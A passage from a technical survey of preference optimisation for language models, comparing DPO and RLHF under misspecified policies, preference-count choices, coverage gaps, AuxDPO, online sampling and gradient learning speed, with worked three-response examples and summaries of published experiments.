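The left side increases with $u$, so the equation has exactly one solution, and it lies between −2 and 1. With equal counts the equation becomes $\sigma(2u)+\sigma(u)=0.694$, which gives $u\approx-0.43$. The local optimum of RLHF is at −0.5, so the two methods give nearly the same value.

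At $u=0$ the left side equals $0.462\,n_{12}-0.231\,n_{13}+0.381\,n_{23}$. If $n_{12}=n_{23}$, this is zero when $n_{13}$ is about 3.65 times as large as each of the others. With a higher share of comparisons between responses 1 and 3, the solution is positive. The policy's expected reward is

$$\frac{e^\theta+2e^{-\theta}}{e^\theta+e^{-\theta}+1},$$

which is below the base policy's value of 1 exactly when $\theta$ is positive. Past the threshold, then, DPO makes the best response less probable and lowers the expected reward. At a beta of 10 the outcomes are as follows.

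| Policy | $u$ | Probabilities of the three responses | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF | −0.53 | 31.6%, 35.1%, 33.3% | 1.018 | 1.009 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 31.9%, 34.8%, 33.3% | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1 and 3 | 1 | 36.7%, 30.1%, 33.2% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 2 and 3 | −2 | 26.9%, 40.2%, 32.9% | 1.073 | 0.941 |

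When people compare almost only responses 1 and 3, the data show that response 1 is better than response 3. The policy can express that only by raising $\theta$, which lowers the probability of response 2. This differs from likelihood displacement, in which the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response fall together. In the last row, DPO fails differently. The policy moves in the right direction and gets more reward than the RLHF policy, but it moves so far that the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

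Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited choices and an exact minimiser, so none of this comes from scarce data or poor optimisation. However, RLHF is guaranteed not to fall below the base policy's expected reward only if its reward model can represent $(1,2,0)$. If the reward model covers only the rewards that the policy can express, training it performs the same projection as DPO, with the same counts. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO then perform equally well, though both may perform badly.

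### Pairs drawn from the base policy

How much of this failure remains depends on how developers choose the pairs. Suppose that reward differences are small, so that every preference is close to even. The KL divergence between two nearly even coin flips is about $2(p-q)^2$, and $\sigma$ has slope $1/4$ at zero. Writing $g=r-\hat r_\theta$ for the gap between the true and the implicit reward, we get

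$$d(p\,\|\,q_\theta)\approx\tfrac18\big[g(x,y)-g(x,y')\big]^2 .$$

The logistic loss has become a squared loss. Now suppose also that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the base policy. The expected squared difference of two independent draws is twice their variance, so DPO minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

Near the base policy, $\hat r_\theta\approx\beta\,s\cdot\Delta$, where $s$ is the score function and $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$. The score functions average to zero for each prompt, so setting the derivative to zero gives

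$$\mathbb E_0\big[(r-\beta\,s\cdot\Delta)\,s\big]=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad ADr=\beta F\Delta .$$

This is the equation for the local optimum of RLHF. Therefore, when reward gaps are small and the pairs come from the base policy, DPO finds the RLHF solution even if the policy cannot express the reward.

Gopalan and colleagues also describe sampling pairs from the base policy, but their counterexample lets the number of each pair vary freely. With a uniform base policy, independent draws would produce the three pairs equally often, and DPO would move the policy in the right direction. The reversal occurs only if the pairs are chosen some other way.

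Equal counts are not the right standard in general. Suppose the base policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. Independent draws then produce the pair 1 and 3 thirteen times as often as the pair 1 and 2, and six times as often as the pair 2 and 3. With a uniform base, these counts would lead DPO to the wrong solution. With this base, DPO gives $u\approx0.36$, close to the RLHF optimum of 0.35 from an earlier section, so like RLHF it raises the expected reward while making the best response rarer. Equal counts would again give −0.43, which is now the wrong direction. The counts should therefore match the frequencies with which the base policy produces each pair, and a fall in the best response's probability does not by itself prove that DPO has failed.

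Other counts still give a projection when the gaps are small, but one that ignores different parts of the reward. A reward change $\delta$ then has no effect on DPO's local solution when

$$\sum n\,\big[\delta(x,y)-\delta(x,y')\big]\big[s(x,y)-s(x,y')\big]=0 .$$

When the pairs come from the base policy, the reward changes that DPO ignores are the null directions of RLHF. In the uniform three-response example, RLHF ignores any change that adds the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO instead ignores changes to the reward of response 2, the best response.

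### The squared loss in published work

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) reach the same equation in *REBEL*, whose algorithm uses a reward function directly instead of people's choices. In each round, the algorithm draws pairs of responses, fits the policy's log-ratios to the reward differences with a squared loss, and then starts again from the new policy. A Gauss-Newton step on this loss replaces the log-ratios with linear approximations and solves the resulting regression. They prove that a single such step is a natural gradient step. It is the ordinary natural gradient step if both responses come from the current policy, but if the second response comes from elsewhere, the averages are taken over a mixture of the two sources. In the first round, where the current policy is the base, the ordinary step leads to the local optimum of RLHF.

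The connection also holds far from the base policy. Shi and colleagues show that the gradient of the RLHF objective is proportional to the gradient of a squared loss on pairs from the current policy. With the constants worked out, this reads

$$\nabla J(\theta)=-\frac1{4\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(g(x,y)-g(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

where the derivative acts on $g$ but not on the distribution that produces the pairs. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the version without a reward, in which a squared loss on log-ratios has the same gradient as the KL penalty. These identities do not require small gaps, because they contain no logistic function. DPO departs from RLHF both because it keeps the logistic loss and because its pairs stay the same as the policy moves.

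### Large reward gaps

The logistic loss matters even when the pairs come from the base policy. In the uniform three-response example, multiply the reward by different factors, keep the counts equal and let beta be large:

| Reward | $u$ under DPO | $u$ under RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2, 0) | −0.0499 | −0.05 |
| (1, 2, 0) | −0.43 | −0.5 |
| (3, 6, 0) | −0.71 | −1.5 |
| (10, 20, 0) | −0.76 | −5 |

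DPO barely responds once the preferences are nearly certain. The policy must get at least one of the three pairs wrong, and the loss on that pair soon outweighs any further gain on the others. Raising beta does not help because the equation for $u$ in this example does not contain it.

Large reward gaps can also make DPO move the policy in the opposite direction from RLHF. This happens with logits $(\theta,-3\theta,2\theta)$, a uniform base, equal counts and the reward $(10,2,0)$. Raising $\theta$ from 0 makes the best response more likely, but it raises the probability of the worst one more and lowers that of the middle one. The gain in expected reward from the best response outweighs the loss from the middle one, so RLHF moves to $u\approx0.29$. DPO moves to $u\approx-0.04$ because people's choices barely reflect how much better the best response is. Gaps of 8 and 10 both make the preference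 almost certain. At a beta of 10, RLHF raises the expected reward from 4 to about 4.03, while DPO lowers it to about 3.995. The loss is small, but it isn't caused by the sampling or the amount of data.

Fresh pairs would not correct the direction either. Online DPO, a variant that draws and labels new pairs from the current policy during training, starts at $u=0$ with the same pairs and so takes the same wrong first step. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler that draws a pair in proportion to

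$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\sigma'\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)},$$

which cancels the slope of the logistic function. With this sampler, online DPO has the RLHF gradient apart from an error term. If rewards span a range of 1 and the implicit reward differences are off by at most 0.1, their bound on the relative error in each squared term is about 5%. With a range of 2 and differences off by 1, it exceeds 200% and guarantees nothing. A restricted policy may be unable to make those differences small, and Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can beat online DPO even with this sampler.

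They also ran small experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large and data on harmless answers. In one, they trained all of the policy's layers on a reward multiplied by 0.4, 1 or 4, and RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the multiplier. In another, they froze the first half of the layers and gave RLHF the true reward, and RLHF again did better. The second result fits the theory of misspecification, though freezing layers may also make training harder in other ways.

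Gao and colleagues compared 2.8-billion-parameter models on summarising Reddit posts, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred their summaries to human ones. DPO on a fixed dataset won 54% of the time, DPO with pairs from the current policy 63%, and the squared loss on reward differences 70%. These results suggest that both the choice of training pairs and the loss matter. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss's shape, because DPO used only which response had the higher reward, while the squared loss used the size of the difference.

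In practice, developers often select pairs for contrast. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues drew five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. If we selected pairs this way in the three-response example, with a uniform base, and then asked people to choose, the pair 2 and 3 would come up six times as often as either of the other pairs. DPO would move to $u\approx-1.08$, which is in the right direction but about twice as far as RLHF, and at a beta of 10 it would score slightly below the base policy on the RLHF objective. On the real model, the selection did not visibly harm the main benchmark result. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 22.9% to 44.9%, and one round of the squared loss on the same pairs raised it to 48.3%. However, the win rate does not include the KL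 penalty, so it would not reveal this kind of overshoot.

### Missing coverage

DPO can also fail because the data leave out responses that the policy might give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) say that a base policy has global coverage if no policy in the class makes any response more than $C$ times as probable as the base does. They assume that DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ over the base policy's responses. If global coverage fails, some policy meets this condition and still has an RLHF objective of minus infinity.

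Suppose the base policy gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of one half each and never gives response 3, responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 0, and beta is 1. A policy that gives the first two responses 45.2% each and the third 9.5% has implicit rewards of −0.1 for responses 1 and 2. The mean squared error is only 0.01, and the DPO loss is at its minimum because the first two responses have equal implicit rewards and the third never appears in the data. But the KL penalty is infinite. A language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is finite in practice. If the base policy gave response 3 a probability of one in a million, the penalty would be about 1.

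Misspecification does not cause this failure, since the base policy is optimal and the class contains it. Gopalan and colleagues object that Song and colleagues show only that such a policy exists, not that DPO would return it. In this example, gradient descent on the exact loss would start at the base policy and stay there.

Song and colleagues' result for RLHF requires less coverage. If no learned reward exceeds $R'$ in absolute value, the optimal policy can gain at most $2R'$ in learned reward over the base, so its KL divergence from the base is at most $2R'/\beta$. The base policy then has to cover only the policies within that divergence. This helps less when $\beta$ is small; with $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.04$, the limit is 50, which excludes very little. Song and colleagues also note that even a bounded divergence allows very large probability ratios.

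They prove that when global coverage does hold, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order $C\sqrt\varepsilon$. This is consistent with the three-response example, where the base policy is uniform and $C=3$, because no policy in that class can bring the mean squared error below 1/2, even after the best constant shift. The bound from their proof is then at least 3, which is more than the whole range of the reward. Coverage guarantees a good policy only if the implicit reward is accurate, which misspecification can make impossible.

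HyPO, the remedy that Song and colleagues propose, also treats a different problem. It adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries, this cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 51%. In the three-response example with too many comparisons between responses 1 and 3, this penalty would pull $u$ from 1 towards 0 but could never make it negative.

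Shared parameters can even help when the data leave out good responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO with a linear policy can raise the probability of the best response although no comparison includes it. An unrestricted policy doesn't link responses in this way, so DPO may raise the probability of a bad response instead.

### A base policy that ranks responses wrongly

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, question the equivalence on other grounds. At the unrestricted RLHF optimum, the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one are the base policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by beta. If the base policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, this sum is negative, and the optimal policy still gives the rejected response more often. Yang and colleagues conclude that the DPO and RLHF objectives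 are equivalent only if the sum is positive for every pair in the data.

This conclusion is too strong for choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the two-response example from the background section, people prefer A but the base policy favours B. At a beta of 5 the condition fails, since the log-odds of A are $-1.386+0.2$, and the RLHF optimum gives A a probability of only 0.234. With unlimited choices, DPO also reaches that optimum, as it did at a beta of 0.5. The condition determines whether their common optimum ranks the responses as people do.

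If each pair has a single label that DPO treats as certain, the DPO loss has no minimum at the RLHF optimum and keeps falling as the log-odds of the preferred response rise. A policy that stops training early can also have a low loss and still rank the responses wrongly. At 0.234 in the example, the loss on a choice of A has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, yet the policy still answers B 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues add that the gradient weakens as the policy approaches even odds, which could keep it favouring the wrong response. This effect is stronger when beta is larger. At even odds, the factor that multiplies the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001 if beta is 5, but only to 0.47 if beta is 0.1.

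All of this can happen with an unrestricted policy. The three-response example, however, satisfies the condition at every beta, because a uniform base policy gives each pair even odds. DPO can still lower the expected reward in that example.

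## Ways to recover the reward directions DPO leaves out

When a policy cannot express the reward behind people's choices, DPO's result depends on the preference counts. One remedy is to add variables to the loss, which can fit the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. An older remedy is to learn the reward with a separate model, as RLHF does.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO, which adds an extra number $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response. The predicted probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ becomes

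$$\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\delta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')-\delta(x,y')\big).$$

Training minimises the DPO loss jointly over $\theta$ and $\delta$, subject to $AD\delta=0$. This constraint confines $\delta$ to null directions, the reward changes that do not change the RLHF gradient at the base policy. After training, only the policy is kept.

Near the base policy, the implicit rewards fill the tangent space and $\delta$ fills the null space. Every reward vector is the sum of one vector from each, so some choice of $\theta$ and $\delta$ reproduces all the true preferences. Each term of the loss then reaches its minimum, whatever the preference counts are. The split is unique, so the policy's part must be the projected reward $Pr$, which gives the local RLHF optimum. Proposition 9 of Gopalan and colleagues states that, for large beta, the $\theta$ that minimises the AuxDPO loss is the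 RLHF optimum, up to a small error.

In the three-response example, the logits are $(\theta,-\theta,0)$ and the base policy is uniform, so the null directions have the form $(a,a,b)$. In a comparison of responses 1 and 2, $a$ cancels, so fitting the true reward $(1,2,0)$ requires $2u=-1$, where $u=\beta\theta$ as before. This gives $u=-0.5$, the RLHF value. The extra variables fit the comparisons with response 3 by setting $a-b=1.5$. If people compare responses 1 and 3 ten times as often as either other pair, DPO gives $u\approx0.40$, which has the wrong sign, while AuxDPO still gives $-0.5$. AuxDPO does need some of the other comparisons, because if people compared only responses 1 and 3, every $u$ would fit the data equally well, with $a-b=1-u$.

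### From all responses to the training responses

There are too many possible responses to store a variable for each, so the practical algorithm keeps one only for each response in the training data, which makes $2n$ variables for $n$ comparisons. It also takes the average in $AD\delta=\mathbb E_0[\delta s]$ over the training responses instead of the base policy's responses.

When few parameters are trainable, AuxDPO can enforce the constraint exactly. It puts the score functions of the $2n$ training responses side by side in a matrix, computes a basis for the null space of that matrix, and trains the coefficients of $\delta$ in that basis. For a large model the matrix is too big, so the algorithm adds a penalty to the loss instead,

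$$\lambda\,\Big\|\frac1{2n}\sum_{i}\big[\delta(x_i,y_{w,i})\,s(x_i,y_{w,i})+\delta(x_i,y_{l,i})\,s(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big\|^2,$$

and evaluates it on one batch of comparisons at a time.

Sampling can reduce AuxDPO to DPO. The full null space is very large, but the matrix of sampled score functions has $d$ rows and only $2n$ columns. If $d$ is at least $2n$, the columns are generically linearly independent, so only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint. Gopalan and colleagues note that $n$ is typically much smaller than $d$, and a single batch contains far fewer responses still.

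In full fine-tuning, then, AuxDPO differs from DPO only because the penalty is soft. The implementation includes a safeguard that keeps $\delta$ from shrinking to zero, so the extra variables generally violate the constraint on their own batch. They may still be useful, because the penalty is small when a pair's two responses have similar score functions and their extra variables have opposite signs. The policy could fit such pairs only with a large parameter change. When $\delta$ fits them, their gradient on $\theta$ shrinks, and the policy learns mainly from comparisons it can fit easily. This is a reasonable form of regularisation and close to the idea behind the theory, but Proposition 9 does not cover it.

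The training responses also have to come from the base policy, as the analysis assumes, but UltraFeedback, the main training set in the experiments, contains responses by many other models. With such responses, the score functions no longer average to zero for each prompt. Shifting the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt can then violate the constraint even though it changes no preference, so the preferences no longer determine the policy.

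If the three-response example has ten comparisons of responses 1 and 3 for each comparison of the other pairs, response 1 appears 11 times, response 2 twice and response 3 11 times. The sampled constraint is then $11\delta_1=2\delta_2$ instead of $\delta_1=\delta_2$. The correct $u=-0.5$ fits all preferences with $\delta=(0,0,-1.5)$, but every other value of $u$ fits them equally well. For example, $u=1$ does so with $\delta=(\tfrac23,\tfrac{11}3,\tfrac23)$. Weighting each response by its base probability divided by its frequency in the data would restore the right constraint, but these weights are very noisy for long responses.

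### The AuxDPO experiments

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on two datasets. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. In the out-of-domain setting, the models trained on UltraFeedback. In the in-domain setting, they trained on 80% of the test dataset and were tested on the remaining 20%. The baselines were DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which penalises a fall in the probability of the preferred response.

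The first measure is accuracy, or how often the model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and setting. The largest differences were on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback, where DPO lowered the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter model by 8% relative to the base model and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. The claim that AuxDPO outperforms every other method is slightly too strong, because IPO gained 14.6% and AuxDPO 12.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, out of domain.

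The second measure is whether the answer that the model generates is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, the percentages are:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO scored below the base model in biology, economics, health, history and law, while AuxDPO scored above it in all ten subjects listed. A 14-point gain on exam questions is large for training on general preference data. The geometry does not predict it, because the theory covers how well a policy performs on the reward behind its training data, and this test measures transfer to a different task. Some of the gain could come from learning to state answers in the expected format.

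An ablation varied the number of trainable parameters by unfreezing the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the model's blocks, with 20 random seeds for each configuration. The in-domain tests also included two smaller configurations, which trained only the last block or only a rank-4 LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a frozen model. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters, but the gains shrank beyond 75%. AuxDPO often beat DPO with the same number of trainable parameters, and clearly so in the two smallest configurations.

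Misspecification would predict an advantage at low capacity, because a policy with fewer parameters leaves more of the reward outside its tangent space. But the null-space argument cannot explain the advantage on these datasets. A rank-4 adapter in the last block of the 1-billion-parameter model has roughly 53,000 parameters, while the training part of RewardBench 2 has roughly 3,000 responses. Because parameters far outnumber responses even for this small adapter, the sampled null space should be trivial. Misspecification alone also does not explain why the gains were larger out of domain than in domain.

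Gopalan and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR 2026, didn't compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF. This is the most important gap, since AuxDPO is meant to approach the RLHF solution. A direct test would label pairs with a known reward, train one policy with AuxDPO and another with RLHF on that reward, and compare their scores on the RLHF objective. The existing results support AuxDPO as a practical improvement on DPO, but they don't establish that it recovers the missing reward directions.

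### Learning the reward separately

A separate reward model can represent the null part of a reward without moving the policy. Shi and colleagues work out when this helps, assuming unlimited preferences, exact optimisation and pairs drawn from the base policy. The answer depends on whether the reward models include the true reward and whether the policies include the unrestricted optimum $\pi_r$:

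| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF can fall short |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO can fall short | Either can win |

One small example yields both of the unequal cases. Three responses have true rewards $(1,1,0)$, the base policy is uniform, and one class is limited so that the third response's reward lies halfway between the other two. If the policy is limited first, its logits are again $(\theta,-\theta,0)$. The DPO loss is symmetric in $\theta$ and has its minimum at zero, so DPO returns the base policy for every beta. RLHF returns a different policy once beta falls below 1/3, because a large $\theta$ of either sign makes the third response rare. At a beta of 0.1, the RLHF policy gives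 nearly all its probability to one of the two good responses and scores 0.89 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

Now suppose the limit applies to the reward model and not to the policy. By the same symmetry, the best reward model is a constant, so RLHF stays at the base policy, while DPO reaches the optimum.

When the reward and policy classes are both too small, a larger reward class does not guarantee a better policy. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, a reward model fits the preferences better than any implicit reward but has twice the true reward's scale. RLHF optimises this inflated reward, moves the restricted policy too far, and scores lower than DPO.

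Which case describes language models is an empirical question. The reward model only has to score a complete response, while the policy has to predict that score at every token through the value function. Shi and colleagues conclude that, at equal size, the policy is more likely to be misspecified. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large, RLHF did better in the test that froze layers of the policy. They also weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and online DPO, which had access to the true preferences, then beat RLHF.

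### Limited data

Even if both classes contain their targets, DPO may need more comparisons than reward learning. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens, where the features of the first token enter the reward with $d$ weights, of which only $k$ are non-zero. Reward learning can use this sparsity. But the optimal policy's first-token weights must also include the value of what the base policy is likely to write next, which can make all $d$ weights non-zero. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is of order $k\log d/n$ for the best sparse reward estimator and $d/n$ for DPO. If only 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so reward learning would need roughly a fourteenth of the data DPO needs, up to constants.

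The sparse estimator behind this result has to search over sets of features, which is impractical when there are many. The proven bound for a computationally efficient version is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is smaller than $d/n$ only when $n$ is below $d^2/(k\log d)$. But the proof that DPO cannot do better than $d/n$ requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, so the separation is still unproven for practical estimators. The separation disappears if a response is a single choice with linear features, because the reward model and the policy then have the same optimal weights.

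Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. Consistent with the theorem, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, particularly with little data. Neither method used a sparse estimator, so sparsity may not explain the difference.

### Why reinforcement learning may win with equal classes

According to the equivalence result of Swamy and colleagues, training a reward model first should bring no benefit if the reward models and the policies cover the same reward functions. The learned reward is then already the implicit reward of some policy in the class, so the projection in the second stage removes nothing from it.

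Their experiments contradict this prediction. They fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policies and reward models from the same checkpoint and training them on the same comparisons. For online training, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst, without adding any human judgments. The loss and hyperparameters were the same as in offline DPO, yet GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online training. A second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap, but a round of online DPO improved a policy that had already finished offline training.

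Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts hardly changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. They also tested whether reward models benefit more from varied data, but online training still improved the offline policy when all comparisons came from one model. Reward models did predict held-out preferences better than implicit rewards, and were better at picking the best of many summaries.

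The explanation they favour is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so the reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches among all policies. They support this with the finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

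Misspecification could instead explain the gap. The two kinds of model shared a network, but a reward model outputs one number for the whole text, while an implicit reward is a sum of normalised token terms, so the two may not be able to represent the same rewards. As data grow, a gap due to limited data should shrink, while one due to misspecification should persist.

### Choosing pairs during training

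In their experiment, Swamy and colleagues used the reward model to label the new pairs. Online DPO can also use fresh human judgments, which add new information. In either case, the preference counts now change as the policy changes.

Shi and colleagues show how online sampling can help a policy that cannot express the reward. Take logits $(\theta,-\theta,0)$ with $\theta$ limited to between −2 and 2, true rewards $(24,12,0)$, a uniform base policy and a beta of 1. Raising $\theta$ above 0 favours the best response but ranks the worst response above the middle one. Offline DPO stops at $\theta\approx0.76$ because comparisons between the middle and worst responses push $\theta$ down. Online DPO samples those comparisons less often as the best response becomes more common, so $\theta$ rises to its limit of 2. This gives an expected reward of 21.0, compared with 15.8 for offline DPO. RLHF with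 a reward model from the same restricted class gives the same result as offline DPO.

The ideal sampler from the previous section, which cancels the slope of the logistic function, has a practical form called PILAF. It sometimes draws both responses from the current policy. Otherwise, it draws one from a policy pushed further from the base, proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\pi_0^{-\beta}$, and the other from a policy pulled back towards the base, proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\pi_0^{\beta}$. In the right proportions, this mixture gives the required pair frequencies. But in the example with two equally good responses, PILAF still leaves online DPO at the uniform policy, because the pairs have the same symmetry as the loss. Changing the pairs changes the weights of the projection, but the policy alone still has to fit every comparison.

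### An unknown link between rewards and choices

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, addresses a different kind of misspecification, in the link function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this function is the logistic function $\sigma$, so DPO infers the wrong rewards if people's choices follow another link. Kallus assumes only that the link is increasing, and lets the data determine its shape.

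If the policy class contains the optimal policy, preferences depend on the two responses only through the difference in their implicit rewards. Econometricians call this a single-index model. An unknown link function can absorb any rescaling of the rewards, so the data cannot determine how far the policy should move. Kallus therefore limits the divergence from the base policy instead of choosing beta. He proposes several methods, including PSPO, OSPO and RSPO. PSPO finds the best-fitting increasing link for every candidate policy and picks the policy with the highest likelihood. OSPO estimates the link by a smooth regression of choices on the difference in implicit rewards, so that small errors in the link have only a second-order effect. RSPO needs only the ranking of the comparisons. Kallus proves that the learned policies converge to the optimal one without knowledge of the link, and tests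 the methods on synthetic data and on Qwen3 models trained with UltraFeedback.

These guarantees assume that the policy class contains the optimum, which is false for the policies in this section. A flexible link does not make up for missing reward directions. In the example with reward $(1,2,0)$ and ten times as many comparisons between responses 1 and 3, PSPO, like DPO, would choose a positive $\theta$ and make the best response rarer. With equal counts, both would choose a negative $\theta$.

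## Which expressible rewards gradient training reaches

A realisable reward can still have little effect on a model, because training stops after a finite number of steps and ordinary gradients move the policy quickly along some reward directions but very slowly along others. Until the policy reaches the optimum of the RLHF objective, it depends on the path training takes, even though the optimum itself does not.

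### The kernel of one gradient step

At the base policy the gradient of the RLHF objective is $ADr$, where the columns of $A$ are the score functions and $D$ holds the response frequencies. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta ADr$. To first order, the log-probability of a response changes by the inner product of its score function with that step. For all prompt-response pairs at once,

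$$\Delta\log\pi\approx\eta\,A^\top A\,D\,r=\eta\,K D r,\qquad K=A^\top A .$$

Each entry of the matrix $K$, called the kernel, is the inner product of two score functions. Written out for one response,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x)\approx\eta\sum_{x',y'}\big[s(x,y)\cdot s(x',y')\big]\;\rho(x')\,\pi_0(y'\mid x')\,r(x',y').$$

Each possible response contributes its reward times its probability under the policy, and the kernel determines how much of that contribution reaches $y$. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the token-level version of this formula.

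A natural gradient step would change the log-probabilities in proportion to the projected reward $Pr$, treating all tangent directions alike. The ordinary step weights them by the eigenvalues of $KD$. These are zero for null directions, and the non-zero ones are the same as those of the Fisher matrix $F$. Near the base policy, with the KL penalty included, the linearised implicit reward $\bar r$ follows

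$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt}=\beta KD\,(r-\bar r),$$

where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the policy has expressed a fraction $1-e^{-\beta\lambda t}$ of the projected reward by time $t$. *Spectral methods* (2026) uses the same exponential law to explain why, in certain situations, neural networks learn some patterns much sooner than others. If $\lambda$ is small enough, a run of ordinary length treats an expressible reward almost as if it were null.

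### Politeness before accuracy

Suppose a prompt has four responses, one for each combination of polite or rude and accurate or inaccurate, and the base policy is uniform. Let $p$ be 1 for a polite response and −1 for a rude one, and let $a$ be 1 for an accurate response and −1 for an inaccurate one. The logits are $\theta_1p+0.1\,\theta_2a$ and the reward is $p+a$. The policy can express this reward exactly, with $\theta_1=1/\beta$ and $\theta_2=10/\beta$, but the eigenvalues of the two directions are 1 and 0.01.

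At a beta of 1, the optimal policy is polite 88% of the time and accurate 88% of the time. When gradient ascent in small steps has made the policy polite 86% of the time, it is still accurate only 52% of the time. Accuracy takes a hundred times as long as politeness to reach 86%. This ratio holds even far from the base policy, because the objective splits into two identical problems that gradient ascent solves at different speeds. The natural gradient would improve both at the same rate.

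Accuracy lags behind politeness because the factor 0.1 makes $\theta_2$ a weak control, not because the reward favours politeness. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Here it would at first move both parameters equally fast, so politeness would change ten times as fast as accuracy instead of a hundred times. In a large network, a reward direction mixes many parameters, so rescaling each parameter separately may not equalise the speeds.

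These predictions also assume that the kernel keeps its shape during training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves as if the kernel were fixed when a prompt turns the task into predicting a masked word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the kernels before and during fine-tuning, although their size changes. A change in size would affect the speed of learning but hardly the order in which things are learned. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning does not necessarily stay in the fixed-kernel regime, but that a penalty pulling the model towards its pretrained state can keep it there. The fixed-kernel assumption is least reliable for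 a long RL run with a small beta.

### When the reward barely varies

The size of the gradient also depends on how much rewards differ among the responses the policy gives. Score functions average to zero for each prompt, so $ADr$ is a covariance, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|ADr\|\le\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still produce almost no gradient if it scores the common responses nearly alike.

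Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved a bound of this kind, with the standard deviation raised to the power 2/3, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, they found many prompts on which the pretrained model's responses all earned about the same poor reward. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the rewards for those prompts.

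Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the gradient cannot recover quickly either. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. For unrestricted policies, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong.

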